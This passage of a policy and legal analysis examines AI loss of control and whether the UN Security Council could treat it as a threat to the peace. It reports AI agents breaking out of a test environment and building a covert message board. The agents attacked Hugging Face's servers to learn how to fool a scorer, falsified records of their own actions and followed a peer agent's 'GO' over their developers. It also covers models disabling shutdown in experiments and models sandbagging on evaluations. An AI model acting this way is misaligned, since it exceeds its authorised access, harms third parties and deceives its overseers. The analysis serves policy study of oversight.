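The differences are in substance as well as vocabulary. The table compares three concerns that governments raised at the Council with two of the main research models of how people could lose control. The entries on speed are partly inferred because few diplomats gave a timescale.

| | AI in war and crime (many Council members) | Unequal power (developing countries, China) | Outside rule over national AI (United States) | Misaligned agent (Carlsmith, Bengio) | Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) |
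|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of danger | Armies, armed groups and criminals | A few countries and companies | International regulators | A capable system with a goal that nobody intended | Competition that replaces human work and decisions |
| Mechanism | Faster attacks, disinformation and less time to decide | Suppliers withhold access or write rules to suit themselves | Central rules slow innovation and concentrate power | The system hides its goal, gains resources and resists correction | Institutions stop needing people, then stop serving them |
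| Speed | Minutes in a crisis; years in an arms race | Years | Years | Possibly hours, after a long period of good behaviour | Years or decades |
| Warning signs | Automated strikes, false alarms and larger cyberattacks | Export limits and little local expertise | Voluntary standards that become hard to refuse | Cheating, false reports and unauthorised copies, or no visible signs | Workers' share of income falls while the economy grows |
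| Who is harmed | Civilians and countries drawn into conflict | Countries without frontier AI | Companies and citizens who lose their say | Potentially everyone | Workers first, then almost everyone |
| Remedy | Laws of war, arms control and policing | Shared computing power, training and a say in the rules | National law and expertise | Proof of safety, better tests and limits on what systems can reach | Ways to preserve people's economic and political influence |

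The remedies can work against each other. Limiting the most capable models would reduce the danger from a misaligned agent, but could widen the gap that developing countries complain about. Spreading AI rapidly would narrow that gap but increase the danger. The United States fears international rules that researchers would consider too weak to stop a system that persistently resisted control. But keeping AI agents away from nuclear command would help under almost any of these accounts.

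### Deception and gradual loss

States mostly leave out the possibility that an AI system might deceive its inspectors. The Seoul ministers and the Panel mentioned deception, but governments' usual remedies depend on a system behaving the same way whether or not anyone is watching. Arms inspectors can assume this of a missile, because although its owners may hide it, the missile itself does not detect an inspection and respond by appearing less powerful.

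An AI model might do something close to this. The United Nations report warns that models may recognise tests and lower their scores on dangerous abilities, whether or not people told them to. Common tests, the measure with the widest support at the Council, would then give governments false confidence. The Panel discusses methods that examine a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, but outside evaluators can use these methods on a company's closed model only if the company gives them much deeper access than they usually get. A treaty on testing would therefore have to specify what inspectors may examine inside a model, even though companies and governments will want to keep this information secret.

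Governments also say little about gradual loss of control. They often discuss jobs, but usually in terms of incomes and training. Kulveit and colleagues are more worried about what happens to people's influence once governments and companies no longer depend on their work. The Panel cites a related economic scenario in which AI automates most tasks, output grows about tenfold and workers' share of income falls from around 60% towards zero. It also notes that countries that rely on taxing labour could face fiscal problems, but it does not connect these concerns to loss of control. In New Delhi, the sociologist Alondra Nelson listed the loss of human autonomy among AI's "systemic" risks, along with manipulation and damage to social cohesion, according to Digital Watch.

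This omission has an ordinary political cause. A minister can announce a training scheme for workers who lose their jobs much more easily than a policy for a future in which voters matter less to the state. A treaty on dangerous models would not address that future either, because every model involved might be working as intended.

### Blame, inequality and escalation

Most of the research models focus on whether an AI system has escaped its developers' control. They leave out a question that matters to diplomats, because a foreign government attacked by an AI system first needs to know whether anyone deliberately used the system against it.

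An AI agent could start a war without having any goal related to war. Suppose an agent escapes from a laboratory in one country and disrupts air traffic control in a rival country. Officials there see an attack coming from the first country's servers. The first country's government says the agent acted alone, which may be true, but it would say the same if it had ordered the attack. Both governments may have to decide what to do before engineers can reconstruct what happened.

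Trying to regain control could make matters worse. If the agent has copied itself to computers in the second country, the laboratory's engineers may want to delete those copies, which would look to that country like another intrusion. Research on containing agents usually treats the people doing the containing as one team, but here they would be officials of two hostile states who do not trust each other's evidence. The Panel is an exception, since it says that rules on liability, oversight and incident reports need to account for attribution.

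Most countries have never had much influence over frontier AI, yet researchers also tend to write about "humanity" losing control, which implies that everyone had it. The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, take no part in major discussions about governing AI. Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, so a model that passes its developer's tests in California may be less reliable in East Africa. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, warned in a press release (United Nations, 2026) of communities becoming "dependent on systems built without them in mind".

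This does not undermine the research models, because an agent that nobody can stop is dangerous in rich and poor countries. But it affects who will accept the proposed remedies. A government that has never been able to inspect or switch off the models its citizens use may not be reassured if developers in San Francisco regain control of them.

The division of work at the UN makes it harder to bring these concerns together. Resolution 79/325 restricts both the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue to civilian AI, while the talks on autonomous weapons focus on decisions to use force. The agent that locks engineers out of a military network is outside the scope of the Panel and the Dialogue because it is military, and it might be left out of the weapons talks because it doesn't use force.

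## What the incidents and experiments show

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved only civilian companies, so the Scientific Panel was free to examine it. It is also the best-documented case of AI agents working against their developer's intentions outside a laboratory. On 26 August, OpenAI published its findings and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, published an independent investigation. The Panel drew on both for the brief it released on 21 September, two days before the Security Council met.

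### From a missing file to an attack

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May, while the company was training several experimental models. OpenAI had meant to keep many of the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. On 12 May, an agent that needed a file it could not reach left a note in shared software asking whether any other agent had it. Agents that found such notes began leaving their own, and by the end of the month they had an improvised message board and a way onto the internet.

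A team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the internet access in late May. According to the company's longer technical report, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff traced it to the message board but advised that the test did not have to stop. The agents' activity then grew so heavy that the shared software failed on 4 July. OpenAI took the software offline and rebuilt it, which wiped the board, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had built a new board.

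According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Roughly 1,200 of them found the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, including more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began.

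Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code, according to OpenAI. An experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

### What the agents were after

Many of the agents on the board had tasks that were impossible to complete as written. OpenAI found that no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before July, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

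The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden codes without breaking into anything. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained each code and reject any obtained by cheating. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI puts more weight on another motive, finding ready-made solutions. METR's explanation is more worrying because agents that learn to fool a scorer can corrupt the measurements developers rely on, while copying an answer is cheating on a single task.

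OpenAI's scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its code. The agents could have submitted the codes they already had, and the attack did not raise their scores.

METR read the agents' chains of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem, and found that agents recognised the attack was unethical and outside their assignment. They joined because the board's research looked useful to all of them and because they had a general inclination to help their "peers". Earlier press accounts had made the agents sound more innocent. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models may not have considered the work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

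OpenAI quotes one agent that looked at the board, called the attack "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent treated this as permission, although its fellow agent had no authority to give it.

Some agents also risked their own tasks to get information for the others. Agents acting as recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing. This behavior looks more like a group's extreme devotion to passing the test than the popular picture of a machine fighting for its survival.

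Some of the agents METR studied tried to hide what they were doing. At least 20% showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% did so on a small scale. In the cases METR saw, the agents reasoned only about deceiving the automatic scorer, not a person. This is somewhat reassuring, but a human investigator would read the same records.

### How it ended

OpenAI did not yet know about the attack on Hugging Face, so nobody there stopped it. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator that METR had identified. METR does not know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents' access on 13 July.

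Agents then returned to OpenAI's systems and gained full control of a cluster of research computers. A security alert on 19 July finally led the company to investigate and start halting the tests. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in without knowing who was behind it, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted.

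METR's evidence has limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They had to use AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading, and they could not question the main model. OpenAI set the dates and could remove confidential material, though METR says it has noted any omission that matters to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

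The agreed questions also left out the things a government would most like to know: how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### What the Panel concluded and what it left open

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presents the incident as a clear real-world warning of one route to loss of control. The press release accompanying its brief quotes Yoshua Bengio telling reporters that the three conditions researchers had long warned about "came together in a real system, not a laboratory".

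The incident shows all three. The misaligned goal, which OpenAI had not assigned, was to pass the test by cheating. The agents were capable enough to discover unknown security flaws and to divide the work among hundreds of agents. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief as finding failures in the environment "in several layers at once", from the isolation of the network to the company's response.

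But each condition is a matter of degree. The agents' goal was narrow, their part in the attack ended when their runs did, and the environment was unusually permissive. Although the system met all three conditions, engineers shut it down within a day or two of noticing it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen, according to the summary of its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The Panel does not take this uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. It also says that people's success in stopping these agents does not show that they could stop more capable ones.

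This restraint is sensible, because one incident at one company, with safeguards deliberately reduced, is not enough to estimate a probability. A diplomat who cites the Panel for the claim that people will probably lose control of AI is going beyond what the Panel found.

By the Panel's definition, OpenAI lost control of its agents in July. The company wiped the message board and the agents rebuilt it, so for a time the company could not reliably constrain them. The episode does not meet the stricter definition in the International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio et al.), because OpenAI regained control fairly quickly once it understood what was happening.

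### Other incidents of 2026

*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the American policy institute IAPS, calls this the first known case of an AI system autonomously choosing a target against its developer's intentions. Others may have happened earlier. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations, in some cases as early as April, during tests the company had misconfigured. Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic reported a fourth hacking incident in September.

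Much less is public about the OpenAI agent that entered the Australian Medicare statistics website in June. Without records like those METR saw, outsiders cannot tell what the agent was trying to do.

OpenAI's problems continued after it tightened its security. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. This time OpenAI noticed and stopped the run. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that the company had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

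Company disclosures are a poor guide to how often such incidents happen, because outsiders don't know how many runs went well. Tests with a known number of runs are better. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, so these rates should not be expected from the product customers use. The increase is still concerning because the newer model is also more capable.

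### Experiments on shutdown

The best-known laboratory tests of whether AI systems resist shutdown come from Palisade Research, an American nonprofit. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models simple problems to solve and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Several leading models sometimes interfered with the shutdown and carried on working, up to 97% of the time in some versions of the experiment.

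The models may have resisted shutdown because they put the instruction to finish the problems ahead of the warning that a shutdown was coming, rather than from an instinct for survival. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tried a similar experiment in 2025 and found that the resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. However, Schlatter and colleagues found that some models still interfered after being explicitly told not to.

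The experiments therefore show that a model may disable an off switch to complete a trivial task, but not that it values its own existence. The agents that gave up their own tasks in July suggest that at least some models do not. The reason a model disables its off switch may not matter much to an engineer trying to halt it, but it matters a great deal for the remedy. Clear instructions and better training might fix a confusion about priorities, while a system that had come to value its own continuation would be harder to correct.

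### Early loss of control or poor security

The July incident has two main interpretations. The first is that it was an early, limited loss of control, caused by goals the agents had picked up in training. The second is that OpenAI ran powerful hacking agents in a poorly guarded environment with the usual safeguards off, and that better security would have prevented the incident.

OpenAI's own findings strongly support the second reading. The company had deliberately reduced the safeguards to measure the most its models could do. It had a system for monitoring agents' chains of thought but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses how many signals the company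 had missed or failed to act on. In *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face*, a commentary for the European think tank cep, Küsters concludes that the real source of risk is the freedom of action people give a model, not the model itself.

OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. METR did not check this figure. Even if it is right, some agents in a large group could still cause harm. If one agent in ten would attack something without those protections and one in a thousand with them, about 30 out of 30,000 agents would still attack despite the protections, and in July a single agent started the main message board.

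Poor security explains how the agents got out and why they went undetected for so long, but not why they looked for a way out or why hundreds of them carried on after recognising that they were attacking an unrelated company. Ordinary software in the same insecure network would not have tried to get out or attacked another company.

Training explains this better. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model and found that training had reinforced attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of the environment. These attempts became more frequent as the run went on, as did unauthorised messages between agents. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a later commentary, adds that a model trained on data that included the earlier messages rebuilt the board within two days of its removal. OpenAI had closed the openings the agents had used, but this had not removed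 the behaviour the model had learned.

The agents' goals were limited, which weakens the case for an early loss of control. OpenAI had set them a hacking task and rewarded success, and they took the hacking too far. They sought access and information because these would help them pass. This resembles the behaviour described by the theory that many different goals lead agents to seek power. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, thinks the theory is too vague to have predicted much, and criticises its use to explain this attack. That criticism is a fair reason not to treat the incident as confirming everything the theory implies. Agents that break into a company to cheat on a test are very different from agents that would resist all human correction, and METR's report does not show whether the first behaviour would lead to the second, or how quickly.

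In a personal essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of METR's investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". Many others agree that it was a major warning shot, and OpenAI uses the same phrase. The claim that it might be the last is a prediction about how future systems will behave, so the July records cannot settle it.

Poor security and the agents' training probably both contributed to the incidents. If poor security was the main cause, good isolation and monitoring should make incidents rare, and agents should seldom try to get out. But if training was the main cause, the breaches may stop while the attempts continue. Companies should therefore count attempts as well as breaches, since reporting only breaches could make a worsening problem look solved.

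Agents' behaviour on impossible tasks would also be informative. OpenAI plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping. If agents usually stop when given that option, the July behaviour was mostly a result of badly designed incentives, and developers can fix it. It would be much more worrying if they stopped during tests but not elsewhere. It would also be serious if agents falsified records to deceive people, since METR has so far found them trying to deceive only a scorer.

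Outside investigators could also look for the cause directly. According to The Decoder, METR wants them to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address that cause. A full investigation might take weeks or months and would need deep access to the company.

The events since July tend to suggest that training is a lasting part of the problem. OpenAI's agents were still getting past restrictions in September, and its newest model still took actions it wasn't authorised to take. But OpenAI caught the September agent and withheld the model, so these cases are also evidence that a developer can sometimes control persistent misbehaviour.

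### Forecasts and present threats

These incidents caused modest harm. Arguments that loss of control could be as grave as a war depend on much more capable systems, and forecasters disagree widely about when those will exist.

In late July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimated that a "weakly general" AI would arrive in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032, a difference of about four years depending on the definition. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of specialists and forecasters with strong track records, reported far later dates. The median was 2050 for the specialists and 2047 for the forecasters, in both cases assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. But the survey used a demanding definition, which required the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every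 occupation that is mainly non-physical.

Individual researchers are at least as divided. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a roughly 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement. Such a system would not quite be AGI, but it would alarm the Council more than most versions of AGI. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has put AGI about a decade away. Yann LeCun still denies that language models are a viable path to human-level intelligence. At the other extreme, the Spanish newspaper Expansión ran a September 2026 article titled "AGI has arrived", although the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that claim in the article.

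People who build AI have an interest in predicting fast progress, and experts who have doubted it for years may be slow to change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute warned that, judging by recent test results, its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* reports that the Scientific Panel's Preliminary Report found the complexity of tasks AI can handle was doubling every four to seven months. Over two years, that complexity would grow about 11-fold at the slower rate and 64-fold at the faster one. Even people who agree that the trend will continue can therefore expect very different systems in 2028.

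Both ranges of dates are difficult for the Security Council, which usually takes up dangers after they have appeared. If the early forecasts are right, AGI will arrive before the countries that join the Council in January 2027 finish their two-year terms. If the later ones are right, the Council's elected seats will change hands about ten times before AGI arrives, and strict measures adopted now could apply to technology that is no longer in use. According to The Straits Times, the Panel describes a similar dilemma, in which governments need solid evidence to regulate well but the evidence cannot keep up with the technology.

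AI agents have already entered a foreign government's website and broken into several organisations. The Council can take these incidents seriously, and governments can ask how often they happen, without choosing a forecast or taking a view of AGI. The incidents do not prove that a catastrophe is close. Members who want such proof before they act should say what would count, for example an agent that keeps running on other people's computers after its developer has ordered it to stop. If the most pessimistic researchers are right, an agent capable of that might also be able to prevent anyone from stopping it afterwards.

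## Whether loss of control could be a threat to the peace in law

The UN Charter does not define a threat to the peace or set a standard of proof for finding one. Under Article 39, the Security Council determines the existence of "any threat to the peace, breach of the peace ...". A breach of the peace usually means fighting between states, and only a state can commit aggression, so if nobody ordered an AI agent to do harm, only "threat to the peace" could apply. The Council has never made such a finding about AI, and the Center on International Cooperation says that the implications of AI for these findings "remain underdeveloped". Lawyers therefore have to reason from how the Council has treated other dangers.

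### From investigation to compulsory measures

Article 24 gives the Council responsibility for peace and security and requires it to follow the UN's purposes and principles. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held in 1971 that Article 25 requires states to carry out the Council's decisions, including those made outside Chapter VII. Whether a paragraph is binding therefore depends largely on its wording. A paragraph in which the Council "decides" something is normally binding, while one in which it "urges" or "encourages" is not.

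Article 34 allows the Council to investigate any dispute, or any situation that might lead to international friction or a dispute. According to *Applying Chapters VI and VII of the Charter of the United Nations* (de Souza Dias, 2021), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, a dispute requires one party to make a claim and another to oppose it. There would be a dispute, for example, if Australia accused the United States of failing to supervise OpenAI and the American government denied it. A situation can exist before anyone makes a claim, but it must be specific, such as a ransomware attack or a series of them. Ransomware in general probably does not qualify. By the same reasoning, an AI agent's intrusion into a government website is specific enough for an Article 34 investigation, but the possibility that AI might escape control is too general.

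After a finding under Article 39, the Council can impose measures short of force under Article 41, which gives a non-exhaustive list of examples. The list includes interrupting "other means of communication", and Security Council Report notes that this phrase offers some support for measures that affect digital networks. An order to disconnect servers that host copies of an escaped agent would fit the article fairly well. Article 41 does not require the owner of those servers to have done anything wrong.

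Article 42 allows the Council to authorise force if it considers Article 41 measures inadequate. The text mentions only air, sea and land forces, but some lawyers think its purpose also allows forcible action by cyber means. In theory, the Council could authorise states to disable a data centre, with malware or a missile, if nothing else could stop a dangerous system running there.

### The limits of the Council's discretion

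In 1995 Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes, argued that the UN Security Council had no power to create the tribunal that was trying him. The tribunal's appeals chamber rejected his argument in a decision that is still the best-known judicial statement on the limits of Article 39. The judges called a threat to the peace "more of a political concept" than the article's other two terms. They added that the Council's discretion was not "totally unfettered", because it had to stay within the purposes and principles of the Charter.

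The Security Council has wide discretion to decide what counts as a threat to the peace. The UN Charter's first purpose is to maintain peace, including by preventing threats to it, so it would be hard to show that an honest finding about an uncontrollable AI system went beyond that purpose. A finding that members had invented to cripple a rival's AI industry would be easier to challenge, but there might be no court to hear the challenge. The ICJ has said that it has no general power to review decisions by other UN bodies. Tadić could challenge the Council's powers only because he was on trial before a court that the Council had set up.

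Courts sometimes review how governments carry out the UN Security Council's decisions. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled European sanctions against Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the Council had listed for alleged links to al-Qaeda, partly because he had no fair chance to contest them. An AI company that the Council sanctioned over a model that escaped human control could try the same argument in Europe.

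The Council's practice suggests a narrower limit. It has called piracy, drug trafficking and food crises threats to the peace, but de Souza Dias finds that the Council has so far looked for at least an indirect link to armed conflict, violent confrontation or material harm. It is unclear whether damage to data alone would be enough. An agent that shut down a hospital's equipment would probably count as a threat, but one that only copied files might not.

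Governments have been cautious too. According to Security Council Report, few of the letters that states send to the UN about cyber incidents invoke Article 39. Albania broke off relations with Iran over an alleged cyberattack in 2022, but did not call the attack a use of force.

### Threats without an aggressor

Council members have several times treated a danger as a matter of international peace even though no state was attacking another. Their exact wording matters because some of it is much closer to Article 39 than the rest.

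| Text | Subject | Key words | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential statement, 31 January 1992 | Non-military sources of instability | They "have become threats to peace and security" | Imposed no obligations |
| Resolution 1308 (2000) | HIV/AIDS | The pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security" | Encouraged prevention, especially among peacekeepers |
| Resolution 1540 (2004) | Spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, especially to non-state actors | Proliferation "constitutes a threat to international peace and security" | Required every state to adopt and enforce laws against it |
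| Resolution 2177 (2014) | Ebola in Africa | The outbreak's extent "constitutes a threat to international peace and security" | Called for aid and an end to general travel restrictions |
| Resolution 2532 (2020) | COVID-19 | The pandemic is "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security" | Demanded a ceasefire in conflicts on the Council's agenda |
| Draft resolution, 13 December 2021 | Climate change | Called for "incorporating information on the security implications of climate change" into the Council's work | Failed because of Russia's veto |

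The 1992 statement has the broadest wording but no binding force. It came from the Council's first meeting of heads of state and government and covered instability in "the economic, social, humanitarian and ecological fields". AI could easily cause economic and social instability. But the leaders left the solutions to the UN membership as a whole, "working through the appropriate bodies", so a government that wanted to keep discussion of AI in the General Assembly could quote the same paragraph.

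Of the three health resolutions, only the one on Ebola uses the language of Article 39. The COVID-19 resolution uses the phrase "likely to endanger", which comes from Chapter VI. Even on Ebola, the Council did not cite Chapter VII or impose sanctions. It can therefore call something a threat to the peace without doing more than asking states to help.

The Ebola outbreak is the closest precedent for a pure loss of control. Nobody had spread the virus deliberately, it crossed borders, and Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone could not contain it alone. The Council linked the disease to peace by warning that an uncontained outbreak could cause civil unrest and worsen security in the countries affected, two of which had recently emerged from civil wars. A resolution on AI would need a similar link, such as evidence that an AI agent had caused blackouts that led to riots, or that two governments were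 blaming each other for its actions.

The Ebola outbreak differs from a loss of control over AI in important ways. The presidents of the three countries had asked the UN for help, whereas a government whose leading company had lost control of a valuable model might prefer to keep outsiders away. No company had made Ebola, so the resolution did not have to interfere with anyone's industry. Ebola had also killed more than 2,000 people by the time the Council voted, while the AI incidents of 2026 did modest damage.

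Resolution 1540 is a better model for a remedy. It required governments to control what private parties did with dangerous technology, and its definition of a non-state actor would cover most AI companies. But it was mainly meant to stop terrorists and traffickers from deliberately obtaining weapons, so it supports France's argument about misuse better than Yoshua Bengio's about loss of control. The Council could use it as a precedent for rules on AI that helps people design pathogens, without having to accept that loss of control is a threat.

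The climate draft shows that a legal argument can achieve little against a veto. Ireland and Niger proposed it, and twelve members voted for it. India voted against it and China abstained, but Russia's vote alone was enough to defeat it, even though the text would not have imposed sanctions. Russia objected that the draft would turn a scientific and economic issue into a political one, and could say much the same about AI. The veto stopped the Council from adopting that text but left open whether climate change can be a threat to the peace.

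Council members that cannot get a text adopted can still issue their own statements. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* reports that on 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international peace that acknowledged significant risks from the irresponsible use of AI. The statement may help build support for a later Council text, but four members cannot make a finding under Article 39.

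### Whether the company's home state is responsible

The Council can find a threat to the peace without identifying who is responsible. But states that suffer damage will want to identify a responsible state, because that state must stop the wrongful act and make amends. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out general rules on attribution, which determine whose conduct counts as a state's. A private party's conduct counts mainly if the state instructed, directed or controlled it, or later adopted it as its own. The United States therefore did not become responsible when OpenAI's agent entered an Australian government website simply because OpenAI is American.

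The ICJ requires a state to have had "effective control" of the particular operation. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the court found that the United States had helped to finance, train and equip the contra rebels, but it did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States. Regulating OpenAI or buying its products is a much weaker connection. Loss of control would make the test even harder to meet, since a government can hardly have had effective control of an operation that the company itself did not control.

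A government that ran the agent itself would be in a different position, because states are responsible for their armed forces and agencies even when these exceed their orders. If a military cyber unit released an agent that then attacked a hospital nobody had selected as a target, the state could probably not escape responsibility by blaming the software. António Guterres told the Council in November 2026 that when civilians die in war, the answer must never be "the algorithm did it", according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*. He also called on technology companies to recognise that they may have legal responsibilities.

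A state may also be responsible for its own failure to prevent harm. The leading case is Corfu Channel, which the ICJ decided in 1949 after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The court held that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, although it did not find that Albania had laid them. It reasoned that no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. The duty to take reasonable steps against such harm is called due diligence, and a state can fulfil it even if the harm still occurs.

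If the American government learned of the Australian intrusion only afterwards, it could not have prevented it or given a warning. But this excuse gets weaker with every incident. American officials now know that agents from at least two leading companies have broken into other organisations' systems. If officials left those companies unsupervised and another agent did serious damage abroad, the injured country could argue that the officials should have foreseen it. Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaches the duty if it should have known of a danger but did not.

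States also disagree about how far this duty applies online. They have agreed in UN talks that a state should not knowingly allow its territory to be used for "internationally wrongful acts" with digital technology, but Security Council Report points out that this norm is voluntary. The wording also fits a runaway agent poorly, because normally only states commit such acts. Under a related norm, states should respond to requests for help when "malicious" activity affects another country's critical infrastructure, but there may be no malicious person behind an escaped agent.

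*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead bases a duty to regulate AI on the precautionary principle and the right to life. Precaution means acting against a serious danger before the science is certain, which suits a risk that nobody can measure. But states have not agreed that the principle is a general rule of international law. Human rights treaties are also hard to apply here, because they mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction. For example, an Australian patient harmed by an American company's AI agent could struggle to rely on the human rights obligations of the United States.

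### A contained breach

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a poor case for the Council because it involved two American companies and ended quickly. Suppose instead that OpenAI's agents had copied private files from a Japanese ministry before the company stopped them.

This incident would be international, but the agents would have done no physical damage and would no longer be running. A finding under Article 39 would go further than the Council's practice so far, although the loose limits in the Tadić decision might not rule it out. The Council would have a clearer legal basis for acting under Chapter VI. Japan could bring the matter to the Council under Article 35 even if it was not a Council member. Council members could discuss it under "any other business", as they did in March 2020 after Georgia complained of a large cyberattack, or hold a formal meeting.

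The Council could also send investigators or recommend a way to settle any dispute. It might encourage the two governments to take their disagreement to the ICJ or to use the UN's directory of national contacts for cyber incidents. By January 2026, 121 states had named a contact in the directory. The ICJ would still need jurisdiction, as it does in cyber disputes generally, according to a national legal position in the Cyber Policy Portal.

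The United States could not veto the meeting, but like any other permanent member it could ordinarily veto an investigation or a formal recommendation. However, Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on decisions under Chapter VI. If Japan accused the United States of failing to supervise OpenAI and the United States denied it, the American ambassador should abstain. But members have applied this rule inconsistently, and a government can try to avoid it by calling the matter a "situation" instead of a dispute. Any of the other four permanent members could veto the decision whether or not the United States abstained.

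### An outage in several countries

Suppose a company's AI agents spread through widely used software and disable hospitals and electricity networks in six countries, and patients die. Two of the countries are hostile neighbours, and each suspects the other of an attack.

The Council would have strong grounds for a finding under Article 39, because the outage has caused deaths and could start a war. De Souza Dias considers the NotPetya attack of 2017 a possible threat to the peace. That malware disrupted businesses, Ukraine's main airport and state banks, and forced workers at Chernobyl to monitor radiation by hand. People launched NotPetya deliberately, but the Ebola resolution shows that the Council can find a threat to the peace even when nobody intended the harm.

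The Council could first use Article 40, which covers provisional measures, to call on the neighbours not to retaliate while investigators worked. Under Article 41, it could require all states to disconnect the servers the agents were using, preserve records and share the technical details needed to find other copies of the agents. The developer's government would have to make the company cooperate. Force under Article 42 would be much harder to justify, and the Council would have no case for bombing a data centre that its host government was willing to switch off.

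Any permanent member could veto any of these steps except holding a meeting. The duty of parties to a dispute to abstain from voting does not apply to decisions under Chapter VII, so the developer's home state could vote against measures directed at the company.

A veto would not prevent the affected countries from claiming a right to act alone. Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence against an "armed attack", and France, Britain and the United States accept that a sufficiently destructive cyber operation can be one. Security Council Report notes that they differ over who can commit such an attack. The United States says the attacker may be a non-state actor, while France says a state must be behind the attack, directly or indirectly. An AI agent acting on nobody's orders would not meet the French condition, and would meet the American one only if software can count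 as an attacker. Governments claiming self-defence must therefore decide who attacked them, while the Council can act under Article 39 without deciding this.

### A developer that cannot stop its system

In the third case, a company tells its government that it has ordered a model to stop, but that copies are still running on rented computers in at least three countries. The copies have not harmed anyone so far.

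This is clearly a loss of control by the Scientific Panel's definition, but under Article 39 the question is whether the system endangers peace. An escaped model that could only send advertisements would not be a threat to the peace, even if nobody could delete it. An escaped model might well be a threat if tests had shown that it could disable power stations, even if it had not yet attacked one. Resolution 1540 was also meant to prevent future attacks, but the Council already knew what nuclear, chemical and biological weapons could do. With an escaped model, it would have to rely on tests and expert judgement. The company's report would at least be better evidence than a rival government's accusation, because companies seldom gain from admitting such a failure.

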